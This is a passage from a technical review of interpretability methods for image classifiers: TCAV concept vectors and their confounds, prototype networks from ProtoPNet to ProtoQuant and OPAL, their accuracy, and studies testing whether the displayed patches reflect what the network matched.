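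A stable direction can still represent something other than its label. In one of Schmalwasser and colleagues' examples, the class "ladybug" responded to polka dots, as expected, but also to stripes, with both methods. They suspect that the "stripes" were blades of grass, which appear in many photographs of ladybugs.

### Horses and pastures

In TCAV, the usual evidence that a CAV represents its concept is high accuracy on held-out pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether this is good evidence in *Probing the Probes*. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to separate 50 pictures with a horse from 50 without one. They then ran it on more pictures without horses and kept 50 that it wrongly classified as "horse". They trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from ordinary pictures without horses, so its training set contained no pictures labelled as showing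 a horse.

They did this for 148 kinds of object, using ResNet-50 and Broden, a collection of images with labelled concepts. On new pictures, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained on mistakes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The CAVs from the two probes had an average similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

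So a probe can reach a respectable accuracy from the things that usually surround a horse. The same paper also contains evidence that ordinary probes don't ignore the animal itself. The network was trained on ImageNet, which has 117 classes of dog. The "dog" CAVs had TCAV scores of about 0.7 for these classes and close to 0.5 for most others, so the direction was related to dogs. A CAV that mixes the animal with its surroundings would fit both results.

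Held-out pictures cannot separate the two parts of such a mixture if horses stand in fields there as well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures and measured the accuracy again:

| How they fitted the CAV | Original backgrounds | Replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Matching the outline of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% |

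Pictures with a pasted background look odd, which may explain part of the fall. Despite its stability, the difference of means did no better than the classifier, and more training pictures did not help it much. If grass appears in 99 of 100 horse pictures, the one picture without grass hardly changes the average, but a classifier can learn from it.

Fitting the CAV to the object's outline reduced the dependence on background, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was low. Ignoring where in the image each activation occurs raised that method's figures to 72.8% and 60.7%. Elisha and colleagues also try to keep the background out. They mask everything except the region that shows a concept, and compute the CAV as the difference between the average activations of these regions and of regions showing other concepts. They then check that the CAV aligns with new examples of the concept and with the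 gradient of the class. This is a sensible way to deal with backgrounds such as pastures, but it cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a beak.

Correlated concepts cause the same problem even without a background. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score includes contributions from concepts that tend to occur with it. Schnoor and colleagues saw this in their bird tests. An attribute may be much more common in some species than in others, so a CAV trained on all the pictures together can partly represent the species. When they compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the results, the share of positive sensitivities sometimes changed considerably. α-TCAV had no effect on this because it only addresses noise in the estimated direction.

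TCAV scores also depend on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues derived conditions under which CAVs for the same concept are inconsistent across layers, which is one reason TCAV can give conflicting scores for a single network.

### Changing the probe dataset

An explanation can change with the source of the pictures used to represent a concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used two probe datasets to explain one network, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) that recognises 365 kinds of scene. The datasets, ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103, both label objects and their parts.

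The simplest of the three methods tested predicts the network's output from a weighted sum of the concepts in an image. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink when the method used the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road when it used Pascal. Another method, NetDissect, names each neuron (one of the network's activation channels) after the concept it responds to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names depending on the dataset. For example, one was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

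Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. The two CAVs for a concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. Yet the CAVs classified their concepts well within their own datasets, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs differ because the datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

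Some of this gap is probably noise from the fitting, since classifier CAVs in Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments had average similarities of just 0.2 to 0.45 when only the random pictures changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared directions rather than TCAV scores, so their result doesn't show how often the conclusion about a concept would change. But 0.08 is low even for noisy classifier CAVs, and the changes in the other two methods also suggest that noise doesn't explain the whole gap.

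They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. For TCAV, this makes it less convenient to use a few pictures from a search engine. They admit the advice is also hard to follow for methods that need large labelled datasets, because there are very few of them.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed and infers the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this explanation makes sense only if beds are easier to recognise than bedrooms. They tested the assumption by training linear models to predict concepts from the activations of a ResNet-18. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks images that contain something above those that don't, and adjusted it to make rare and common things comparable.

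The median for the concepts in Broden was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the 365 scene classes. In a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. For ten scene classes, the comparison also covered the top five concepts according to IBD, a method that splits a prediction into weighted concepts and a remainder. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

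Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a correct explanation must use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is a little too strong, because a network could combine weak signs, such as faint responses to tiles and taps, and recognise bathrooms better than it recognises either tiles or taps. The comparison is also uneven, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while the concepts were learned only by a linear model on top of existing activations. A linear model is still the right test for TCAV, since a CAV comes from one. If that model can hardly detect screen doors, a TCAV score for "screen door" probably measures something else.

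### How many concepts people can use

A list of scores is useful only if people can connect it with what they see in an image. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person ten images. Some participants saw explanations built from 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which concepts were present in each image, saw the resulting scores for four classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen. Others saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

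| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time, so all four kinds of explanation helped. The concepts were barely better than the example images and took longer, though the results varied widely between people. The test also favoured the concepts, because the researchers used only images for which correctly marked concepts led to the network's answer. The errors therefore began with people missing or misjudging concepts.

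The participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how many of the network's predictions each one explained correctly. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues take 32 as the upper limit. This limit is based mainly on the participants' preferences, since recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts and nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Even so, 32 is far below the 1,197 concepts that NetDissect uses.

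### Altered examples

Brown and Kvinge showed that someone can deliberately change which concept appears important by subtly altering the concept pictures, without changing the network. They made stripes look irrelevant to zebras and made corgis look important for recognising honeycombs. The effect persisted across runs with 70 different sets of random pictures, because every run used the same altered concept pictures. Pictures altered with one network in mind could also distort TCAV scores on another.

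In a 2026 conference paper comparing FastCAV with the pattern-based CAV, Schnoor and colleagues point out that a CAV also depends on the pictures that do not show the concept, which users choose rather arbitrarily. As a worst case, they manipulated a CAV for a small image classifier and moved the TCAV scores of its classes up or down. An outside auditor would therefore need to see both sets of pictures, or preferably collect new ones, before relying on somebody else's TCAV scores.

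### A concept missing from the list

Better example pictures and better estimators improve TCAV scores only for the concepts that someone has chosen to test. Rahman and colleagues used the seven features of a checklist by which doctors assess skin lesions, such as streaks and a blue-whitish veil. They also cite a study of a certified melanoma classifier in which surgical ink on the skin raised the melanoma scores. The share of harmless lesions that the classifier correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Because ink is not on the checklist, someone who audited that classifier with the seven features would have no score for ink, even if they repeated every run, verified every CAV on new pictures and used the most stable estimator.

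The user could not see the gap from the seven scores either, because TCAV scores are not shares of a total and so leave no unexplained remainder. The ink could even make a listed feature look more important if doctors tended to mark lesions with that feature and its CAV picked up some of the ink's effect. IBD does calculate a remainder for what its concepts don't explain. A large remainder can be a sign that something is missing, but the user still has to find out what it is.

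## How does a prototype network classify an image?

ProtoPNet computes its class scores from the similarities between image patches and prototypes. Chen and colleagues trained the network on bird photographs labelled only with the species, and it learned the prototypes during training.

### From distances to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with a backbone, which consists of the layers of an ordinary network, such as ResNet, up to the last feature map. The backbone was already trained on ImageNet, so it responds to many visual patterns. Two added layers then set the number of activations at each grid position to $D$, which is 128, 256 or 512, whichever works best. The result is a 7 × 7 × $D$ feature map, or 49 vectors of $D$ numbers each.

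A prototype is a vector of the same length, so it has the size of a single grid position (1 × 1 × $D$). Each class has ten prototypes of its own. With 200 bird species, that makes 2,000 prototypes and 98,000 comparisons for every photograph. For each comparison, the network subtracts the prototype from the vector at a grid position, squares the differences and adds them up. This gives the squared distance $d^2$, which it converts into a similarity:

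$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2. A very distant patch scores almost 0, and no patch scores less than 0.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. A head prototype can therefore match a sparrow's head anywhere in the picture, and a second head does not add to the score.

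Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best similarity is 3.954 to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If we ignore $\epsilon$, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Because the logarithm gives a lot of weight to very close matches, reducing the squared distance by 0.01 would add 0.68 to the first similarity but less than 0.03 to the second.

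The last layer multiplies every similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With just these two prototypes, the scores would be:

| Prototype | Clay-coloured sparrow | Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow's head | 1 × 3.95 = 3.95 | −0.5 × 3.95 = −1.98 |
| Brewer's sparrow's head | −0.5 × 1.45 = −0.72 | 1 × 1.45 = 1.45 |
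| Class score | 3.23 | −0.53 |

Later in training, the negative weights shrink towards 0. If they reached 0, the scores would be 3.95 and 1.45, and the softmax would turn them into probabilities of about 92% and 8%. The real network does the same sum with ten prototypes for each of 200 species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, a head prototype scored 6.499 and a wing prototype 4.392, and both counted towards that species.

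### Three stages of training

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues adjust the backbone and the prototypes together and leave the last layer's weights at 1 and −0.5. They minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the right class a low probability. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the other two terms matter. For $n$ training images, the cluster loss is

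$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\text{own class}}\ \min_{z\,\in\,\text{patches of image } i} \lVert z - p\rVert^2$$

For each image, the cluster loss takes the squared distance between the closest pair of patch and own-class prototype, then averages these distances over the images. Minimising it pulls at least one patch of every sparrow photograph towards at least one sparrow prototype. The separation loss uses the same formula with the prototypes of all the other classes and a minus sign in front, so minimising it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

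The cluster loss only requires one patch to be close to one prototype, so the ten prototypes of a class can be redundant, and the matching patch can show background instead of any part of the bird. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, lists both problems among the main weaknesses of these networks. Chen and colleagues can remove some of the background prototypes automatically, because the training patches nearest to these prototypes tend to come from several classes.

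At the end of the first stage, a prototype is still an abstract vector that may not match any real patch. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest patch from the training images of its class:

$$p \leftarrow \underset{z\,\in\,\text{training patches of the class}}{\arg\min} \lVert z - p\rVert$$

After this step, the prototype is exactly the vector that the backbone produces at one position of one training photograph. A user can look up the photograph. (Deciding which of its pixels to show is a separate step, because the prototype itself contains no pixels.)

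The third stage adjusts only the weights of the last layer, minimising the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. Chen and colleagues added this penalty to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which a bird counts as a Brewer's sparrow partly because it does not resemble a clay-coloured one. Elhadri and colleagues describe the last layer as restricted to positive weights, but the original method only pushes the negative ones towards zero, and not all of them reach it. According to *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), every prototype in a traditional ProtoPNet has a slight influence on every class. The image's similarities to a species' own ten prototypes therefore account for most, but not quite all, of that species' score.

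### What projection can change

Projection moves the prototypes after the backbone has adapted to them, which could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that the network classifies an image correctly before projection and that each class has $m$ prototypes. Under certain assumptions, the score of the right class falls by at most

$$\Delta = m\,\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

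and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the right class was ahead by at least $2\Delta$, the prediction therefore stays the same.

The theorem's main assumption is that each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the limit on this movement. The prototypes of the correct class must also be fairly close to the image already, and each prototype's nearest patch must be the same before and after the move. The theorem also assumes weights of 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others, but the weights for other classes are −0.5 at the first projection.

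With ten prototypes per class, $2\Delta$ lies between 13.9 and 16.2 for every possible $\delta$, so the right class must lead by an average of about 1.4 or more per prototype for the theorem to apply. The clay-coloured head led the Brewer's head by 2.5, so a clear photograph could meet this condition. The theorem gives no guarantee for photographs in which two species have nearly equal scores, where a small change is most likely to alter the predicted class.

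### A tree of prototypes

A ProtoPNet for 200 species gives the user 2,000 similarities to consider, and later designs try to reduce this number. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a network that replaces the weighted sum with a binary tree and has one prototype at each branching point. If $d$ is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch of the image, the image goes right with probability $e^{-d}$ and left with probability $1 - e^{-d}$. The probability of going right is 90% at a distance of 0.1 and 14% at a distance of 2.

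Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a learned probability for every class. The weight of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. One path to the scarlet tanager, for example, requires a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye. If these three steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the leaf would have a weight of about 0.65. The prediction is the weighted average of the class probabilities in all the leaves.

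A prediction averaged over hundreds of leaves is no easier to follow than a ProtoPNet's, so Nauta and colleagues tested using only the leaf with the largest weight. The prediction stayed the same for 99.9% of the test images. The user then follows only one path, with 8.3 decisions on average and nine at most. Nauta and colleagues also removed branches whose leaves gave all classes nearly equal probabilities, which left about 202 of the original 511 prototypes.

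ProtoTree needs no cluster or separation loss, and it projects its prototypes only once, after training. By then the prototypes were so close to real patches that projection left the accuracy practically unchanged, at 82.2%. This result is more reassuring than the theorem about ProtoPNet, at least for this network, because it was measured on all the test images.

However, the tree brings back reasoning by elimination. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object that a tree could classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings. A sparrow may lack all of these features, but so do many other birds.

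### Shared prototypes

ProtoPool, a network by Rymarczyk and colleagues, keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum but lets classes share prototypes. Prothonotary warblers and Wilson's warblers, for example, are both mainly yellow. In ProtoPNet, each species needs its own prototype for yellow feathers, and the separation loss hinders both by pushing patches of one species away from the prototypes of the other. In ProtoPool, all 200 species share one pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has a few slots, and during training each slot gradually settles on a single prototype from the pool. An extra loss stops a species from filling two slots with the same prototype.

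ProtoPool also changes how an image scores against a prototype. As Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, write it, the score is the highest similarity minus the average over all grid positions:

$$g = \max(a) - \text{mean}(a)$$

In one of Rymarczyk and colleagues' examples, a prototype of black and white striped wings had a maximum similarity of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so its score was 5.58. A prototype of plain sky that matched the whole picture with similarities of around 6 would score close to 0. The rule therefore favours features that occupy a small part of the image. This reduces the influence of uniform backgrounds, but it also lowers the score of any real feature that covers most of the picture.

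### Scoring sheets that can stay blank

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) warn that training on class labels can produce prototypes that make no sense to a person. They imagine a set of drawings in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network trained to bring together images of the same class could learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog, which would classify the drawings perfectly.

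PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it is trained on any labels. Nauta and colleagues make two altered versions of each training image, using changes that a person would regard as harmless, and train the network to assign the same prototype to both versions of a patch. A second loss makes sure that the network uses all its prototypes. They then add the labels and train the whole network together.

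PIP-Net has no stored vectors to compare with. Each of the backbone's activations serves as a prototype, 768 of them in the version with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. At every grid position, a softmax turns the activations into shares that add up to 1, ideally with nearly everything going to one prototype. The highest share anywhere in the image is the prototype's presence score. The class score is

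$$o_k = \sum_j w_{jk}\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the presence score of prototype $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is its weight for class $k$. The weights cannot be negative, and training drives more than 99% of them to zero. If a class had weights of 2 and 3 for two prototypes with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8, its score would be 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2.

On the bird photographs, the ConvNeXt version of PIP-Net used 495 prototypes in total but only about four to explain the predicted class of a given image. The reduction seems specific to PIP-Net. *ProtoMask* (2025) compared several prototype networks on the same datasets, and only PIP-Net reduced the number of prototypes on all of them.

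Since every score is a sum of positive evidence, an unfamiliar image can score near zero for every class, and PIP-Net can then abstain. To test this, Nauta and colleagues trained a network on cats and dogs and set thresholds that 95% of the pet photographs passed. So did 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. The weaker result for birds is unsurprising because the shares at each position always add up to 1, so anything unfamiliar is still represented as a mixture of known prototypes, and a bird's eyes and outline may resemble a cat's.

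PIP-Net records only whether a prototype is present, so it cannot distinguish two classes by how many times a part appears. ProtoPNet has the same limitation because it also keeps only the best match for each prototype.

### A prototype layer on a frozen backbone

The networks described so far all retrain the backbone. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the backbone unchanged and replaces only the last step. It first learns a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as prototypes, from the vectors that the backbone produces, without using labels. Each patch belongs to the codebook entry with the highest cosine similarity, and training moves each entry towards its patches.

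The decision rule resembles PIP-Net's. For prototype $c_m$ and the vector $z$ at a grid position, the share is

$$p_m = \frac{e^{\alpha \cos(z,\,c_m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\alpha \cos(z,\,c_{m'})}}$$

A large $\alpha$ gives nearly the whole share to the most similar prototype. The network again takes the maximum over the grid and multiplies it by non-negative weights.

Janusz and colleagues describe these prototypes as grounded in the training data, but the grounding is looser than in ProtoPNet because training pulls each prototype towards a group of patches and never sets it equal to one of them. Freezing the backbone nearly halves the time each round of training takes and lets a developer disable a prototype without retraining the network. However, the result is still a new classifier with its own predictions, so its explanations do not automatically apply to the original one.

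### Accuracy from 2018 to 2026

Researchers usually test prototype networks on CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird and compared ProtoPNet with an ordinary network on six backbones. The largest drop in accuracy was 3.5 percentage points, from 81.5% to 78.0% with ResNet-152. On two older backbones, ProtoPNet was 1.5 and 2.9 points more accurate.

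Three ProtoPNets with their scores added together reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped photographs, close to the best networks of the time. On full photographs, combining three networks raised accuracy to 80.8%, from 72.7% to 75.7% for each network separately. But three networks have 6,000 prototypes in total, so the combined explanation is three times as long.

ProtoPool later reached 85.5% with only 202 prototypes, but a good part of this improvement probably came from the backbone. Rymarczyk and colleagues had trained it on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. With backbones trained on ImageNet, ProtoPool reached 80.3% and 81.5%.

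In 2026, the best prototype networks come close to ordinary ones or even outperform them. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, give each class five fixed directions, perpendicular to those of all other classes, and train the backbone to align its activations with them. This removes the need for projection and for the additional losses. Their results and ProtoQuant's look like this when each is set beside an ordinary network from the same paper:

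| Prototype network | Backbone | Ordinary network | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2018, cropped) | ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ProtoQuant (2026) | ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| ProtoQuant (2026) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| OPAL (2026) | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 80.8% |
| OPAL (2026) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| OPAL (2026) | EfficientNet-V2 L | 84.1% | 86.9% |

ProtoQuant is more accurate than OPAL on each backbone they share, even though OPAL outperforms its ordinary counterpart in all three rows and ProtoQuant falls short of its own in both. This is possible because the ordinary networks differ so much. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 84.5% in the ProtoQuant paper but 72.6% in the OPAL paper, so a gain over the baseline may partly reflect a weak baseline. Carretero and colleagues also compare OPAL with earlier prototype networks, but their figures for ProtoPNet,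 ProtoTree and ProtoPool are identical to those in the original papers, which used older backbones.

*Diverse by Design* (2026) tries to make prototypes cover more varied parts of the bird rather than to achieve a higher score. It reached 81.6% with 2,000 prototypes and DenseNet-161, compared with 80.1% for ProtoPNet with the same backbone in 2018.

Accuracy also depends on how many prototypes the user will accept in an explanation. ProtoQuant reached 87.8% on the birds when every class could use the whole codebook. When Janusz and colleagues kept only each class's ten most heavily weighted prototypes, accuracy fell to 67.2%, but further training raised it to 86.1%. This last figure is the fairer one to compare with ProtoPNet, which also has ten prototypes per class.

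On ImageNet, which has a thousand very different classes, ProtoQuant reached 77.9% accuracy with ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network. With two larger backbones, the gaps were 1.3 and 0.6 points. Prototype networks now look competitive on birds and ImageNet, although a survey by Elhadri and colleagues, which covers work up to 2025, describes their performance as non-competitive. The survey also raises practical problems that higher accuracy does not solve. Training involves several stages and many settings, and two runs on the same data can produce different prototypes.

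### The case for the design

The main argument for a prototype network is that it uses the comparisons to classify the image. A researcher could find the training patches that most strongly activate a filter in any ordinary network and present them as the filter's prototypes. Chen and colleagues point out that such patches would play no part in the classification, so the explanation might not be faithful. In ProtoPNet, one can calculate how much lower the score for the clay-coloured species would have been if the similarity to its head prototype had been 1 instead of 3.954.

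A ProtoTree makes errors easier to trace because a user can follow the path of a misclassified bird photograph through the tree and find the decision where it went wrong. TCAV's score describes a whole class, so it can't be used to trace an error in a single photograph.

The other argument for prototype networks is that nobody has to name a concept or collect pictures of it. The network needs only the training images and their labels, and it can learn features that no one has a word for. It can also learn unwanted features. Nauta and colleagues found a ProtoTree that used a green leaf to distinguish grey catbirds from black terns, because the terns in the training photographs were usually surrounded by sky or water. They had not been looking for leaves, but the leaf appeared as one of the tree's prototypes.

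Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two but does not guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful, which depends on what the opaque backbone has learned to represent as similar.

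## Does the patch shown to the user tell what the network matched?

Because ProtoPNet's prototypes contain no pixels, Chen and colleagues need a separate procedure to show a user which part of a photograph matched. The classification does not depend on this procedure, so the patch it shows can mislead even when the network works as designed.

### From a grid position to a rectangle

Chen and colleagues enlarge a prototype's 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, interpolating smoothly between positions. They keep the pixels at or above the 95th percentile and draw the smallest rectangle around them. They use the same steps to get the picture of the prototype from its training photograph and the picture of the matching region from a new photograph.

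A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so about 2,500 pass. If they form one round blob, the rectangle is about 57 pixels wide, while the square that a grid position nominally stands for is 32 pixels wide. If they form two blobs, such as one on the head and one on the tail, the rectangle also covers everything in between. The number of pixels that pass would be the same whether the network had used 200 pixels or 20,000, and even a photograph that contains nothing like the prototype gets a rectangle.

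The enlargement assumes that a grid position depends on the pixels at the same place in the photograph. In ResNet-50, however, the receptive field of a position in the last grid is wider than the image. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, and note that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have far more influence than those at the edge, as Luo and colleagues showed for simplified networks. The rectangle may therefore still show roughly what the network matched, but this has to be measured.

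### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the enlarged map with two methods that start from the similarity at the best-matching position and work backwards to the pixels. SmoothGrads calculates how much each pixel affects the similarity and averages the results over noisy copies of the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) divides the similarity among the activations of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels.

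The team then blackened the pixels that each method ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, and measured what fraction of the similarity remained. A low fraction means that the method found pixels the network relied on. These are the averages for new bird photographs, with a random ranking for comparison:

| Network (ResNet-50) | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
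| ProtoPNet | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The patch ProtoPNet shows is an imprecise guide to what the network matched, but it is clearly better than chance. ProtoTree sets every grid position except the best one to zero before enlarging the grid, and the patch it shows is hardly better than chance.

A misplaced rectangle can make a network look biased toward the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured the share of patches that had less than 5% of their area on the bird. For ProtoTree, the share in new photographs was 51.9% with the network's own display but only 0.5% with PRP. For ProtoPNet, it fell only from 8.8% to 8.0% with ResNet-50 and from 23.3% to 16.6% with VGG19, an older backbone. The ProtoTree and ProtoPNet results are not quite comparable, because the team cropped ProtoPNet's photographs to the bird, which left less background for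 a rectangle to cover.

These results cast some doubt on whether a ProtoTree used the green leaf to tell catbirds from terns, as it seemed to. Xu-Darme and colleagues show a similar case, where a ProtoTree appears to compare tree branches but PRP indicates that it also uses the bird. The leaf may well have mattered, but the displayed patch is weak evidence that it did.

A defender of prototype networks could reply that only the display is at fault, and that it can be replaced without retraining. The team also found that the similarity often depends on a small area. When they deleted pixels from the prototypes' own training photographs in the order given by PRP, ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 lost 80% of the similarity before 2% of the image was gone, which is about 1,000 pixels, or roughly one 32 × 32 square. ProtoTree, and ProtoPNet with VGG19, needed about 7% for the same drop.

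I think these figures understate the area, because a prototype matches its own training photograph perfectly and the logarithm in the similarity formula exaggerates small departures from a perfect match. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 halves the similarity, from 9.2 to 4.6.

### Changing everything outside the rectangle

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only the part of the photograph outside the rectangle. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a rectangle around the 10% of pixels that matched it best, twice as many as Chen and colleagues keep. They then adjusted the pixels outside the rectangle in 40 small steps, each chosen to reduce the similarity. If the match depended only on the rectangle, these changes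 would not affect the similarity.

They tested four networks, each with a ResNet-34 backbone. One, TesNet, resembles ProtoPNet but measures similarity by projecting a patch's vector onto the prototype instead of by distance. In the table, the shift is the share of the total area covered by the old and new rectangles that lies in only one of them.

| Network | Shift of the rectangle | Similarity lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
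|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

In ProtoPNet, the chosen prototype also dropped below an average of 13.5 prototypes of other species. The wide receptive field is a plausible cause, because ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% of its similarity score with VGG16 as its backbone, which has a narrower receptive field.

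The test searches for the most damaging changes, which are rare in ordinary photographs. Even with these changes, ProtoPNet kept about three quarters of its similarity. The rectangle therefore often contains most, but not necessarily all, of what the network matched.

Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to depend less on the surroundings. In half of the training images, they covered one to six random rectangles with grey or noise. They also ran each image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. With both changes, ProtoPNet's loss of similarity fell from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76.5%.

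Covering random rectangles alone reduced the loss to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. It is an attractive first step because it adds almost no training time, while the second pass adds about 40%. ProtoPool's loss fell much less, from 11.2% to 8.4%. Sacha and colleagues suggest that its scoring already favours local features.

### A bird's head on its stomach

Seeing where the network found a match helps only if its similarity scores resemble human judgments of similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that patches with a high similarity score should look alike to people, and that patches that look alike to people should get a high score. They trained ProtoPNets with three backbones on the bird photographs and found exceptions to both requirements.

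For the first condition, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then added noise too faint for a person to see, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The noise was chosen to lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. In their examples, the network then matched the head prototype to the stomach with a very high score, while the predicted species stayed correct. A user would see a head compared with a stomach and couldn't tell why from the explanation.

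Hoffmann and colleagues admit that this is not very surprising, because neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such noise. Their second experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. They saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, left those of the other 100 species unchanged, and trained new networks on the mixture. JPEG compression leaves slight traces that most people would not notice. Similar differences could arise by accident if the photographs of different classes came from different sources.

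They then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly and noted the prototype with the highest similarity. When they replaced each photograph with its uncompressed original, the similarity to that prototype dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although the two versions looked almost the same. The network had evidently learned to use the compression traces, but the explanation showed only two patches of birds. Even if the patches were located correctly, the user would not have learned from them that compression affected the match.

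Hoffmann and colleagues present their paper as a call for caution and do not conclude that prototypes are useless. They report that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. They worry more about medical images than birds, because most people can see that a bird's stomach is not its head, but few could spot a similar mistake in a scan.

### Birds explained by cars

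A prototype network can classify birds accurately with prototypes that contain no birds. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) experimented with ProtoViT. Its backbone is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and lets each one draw information from all the others. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four such patches, and its similarity to an image can reach 4.

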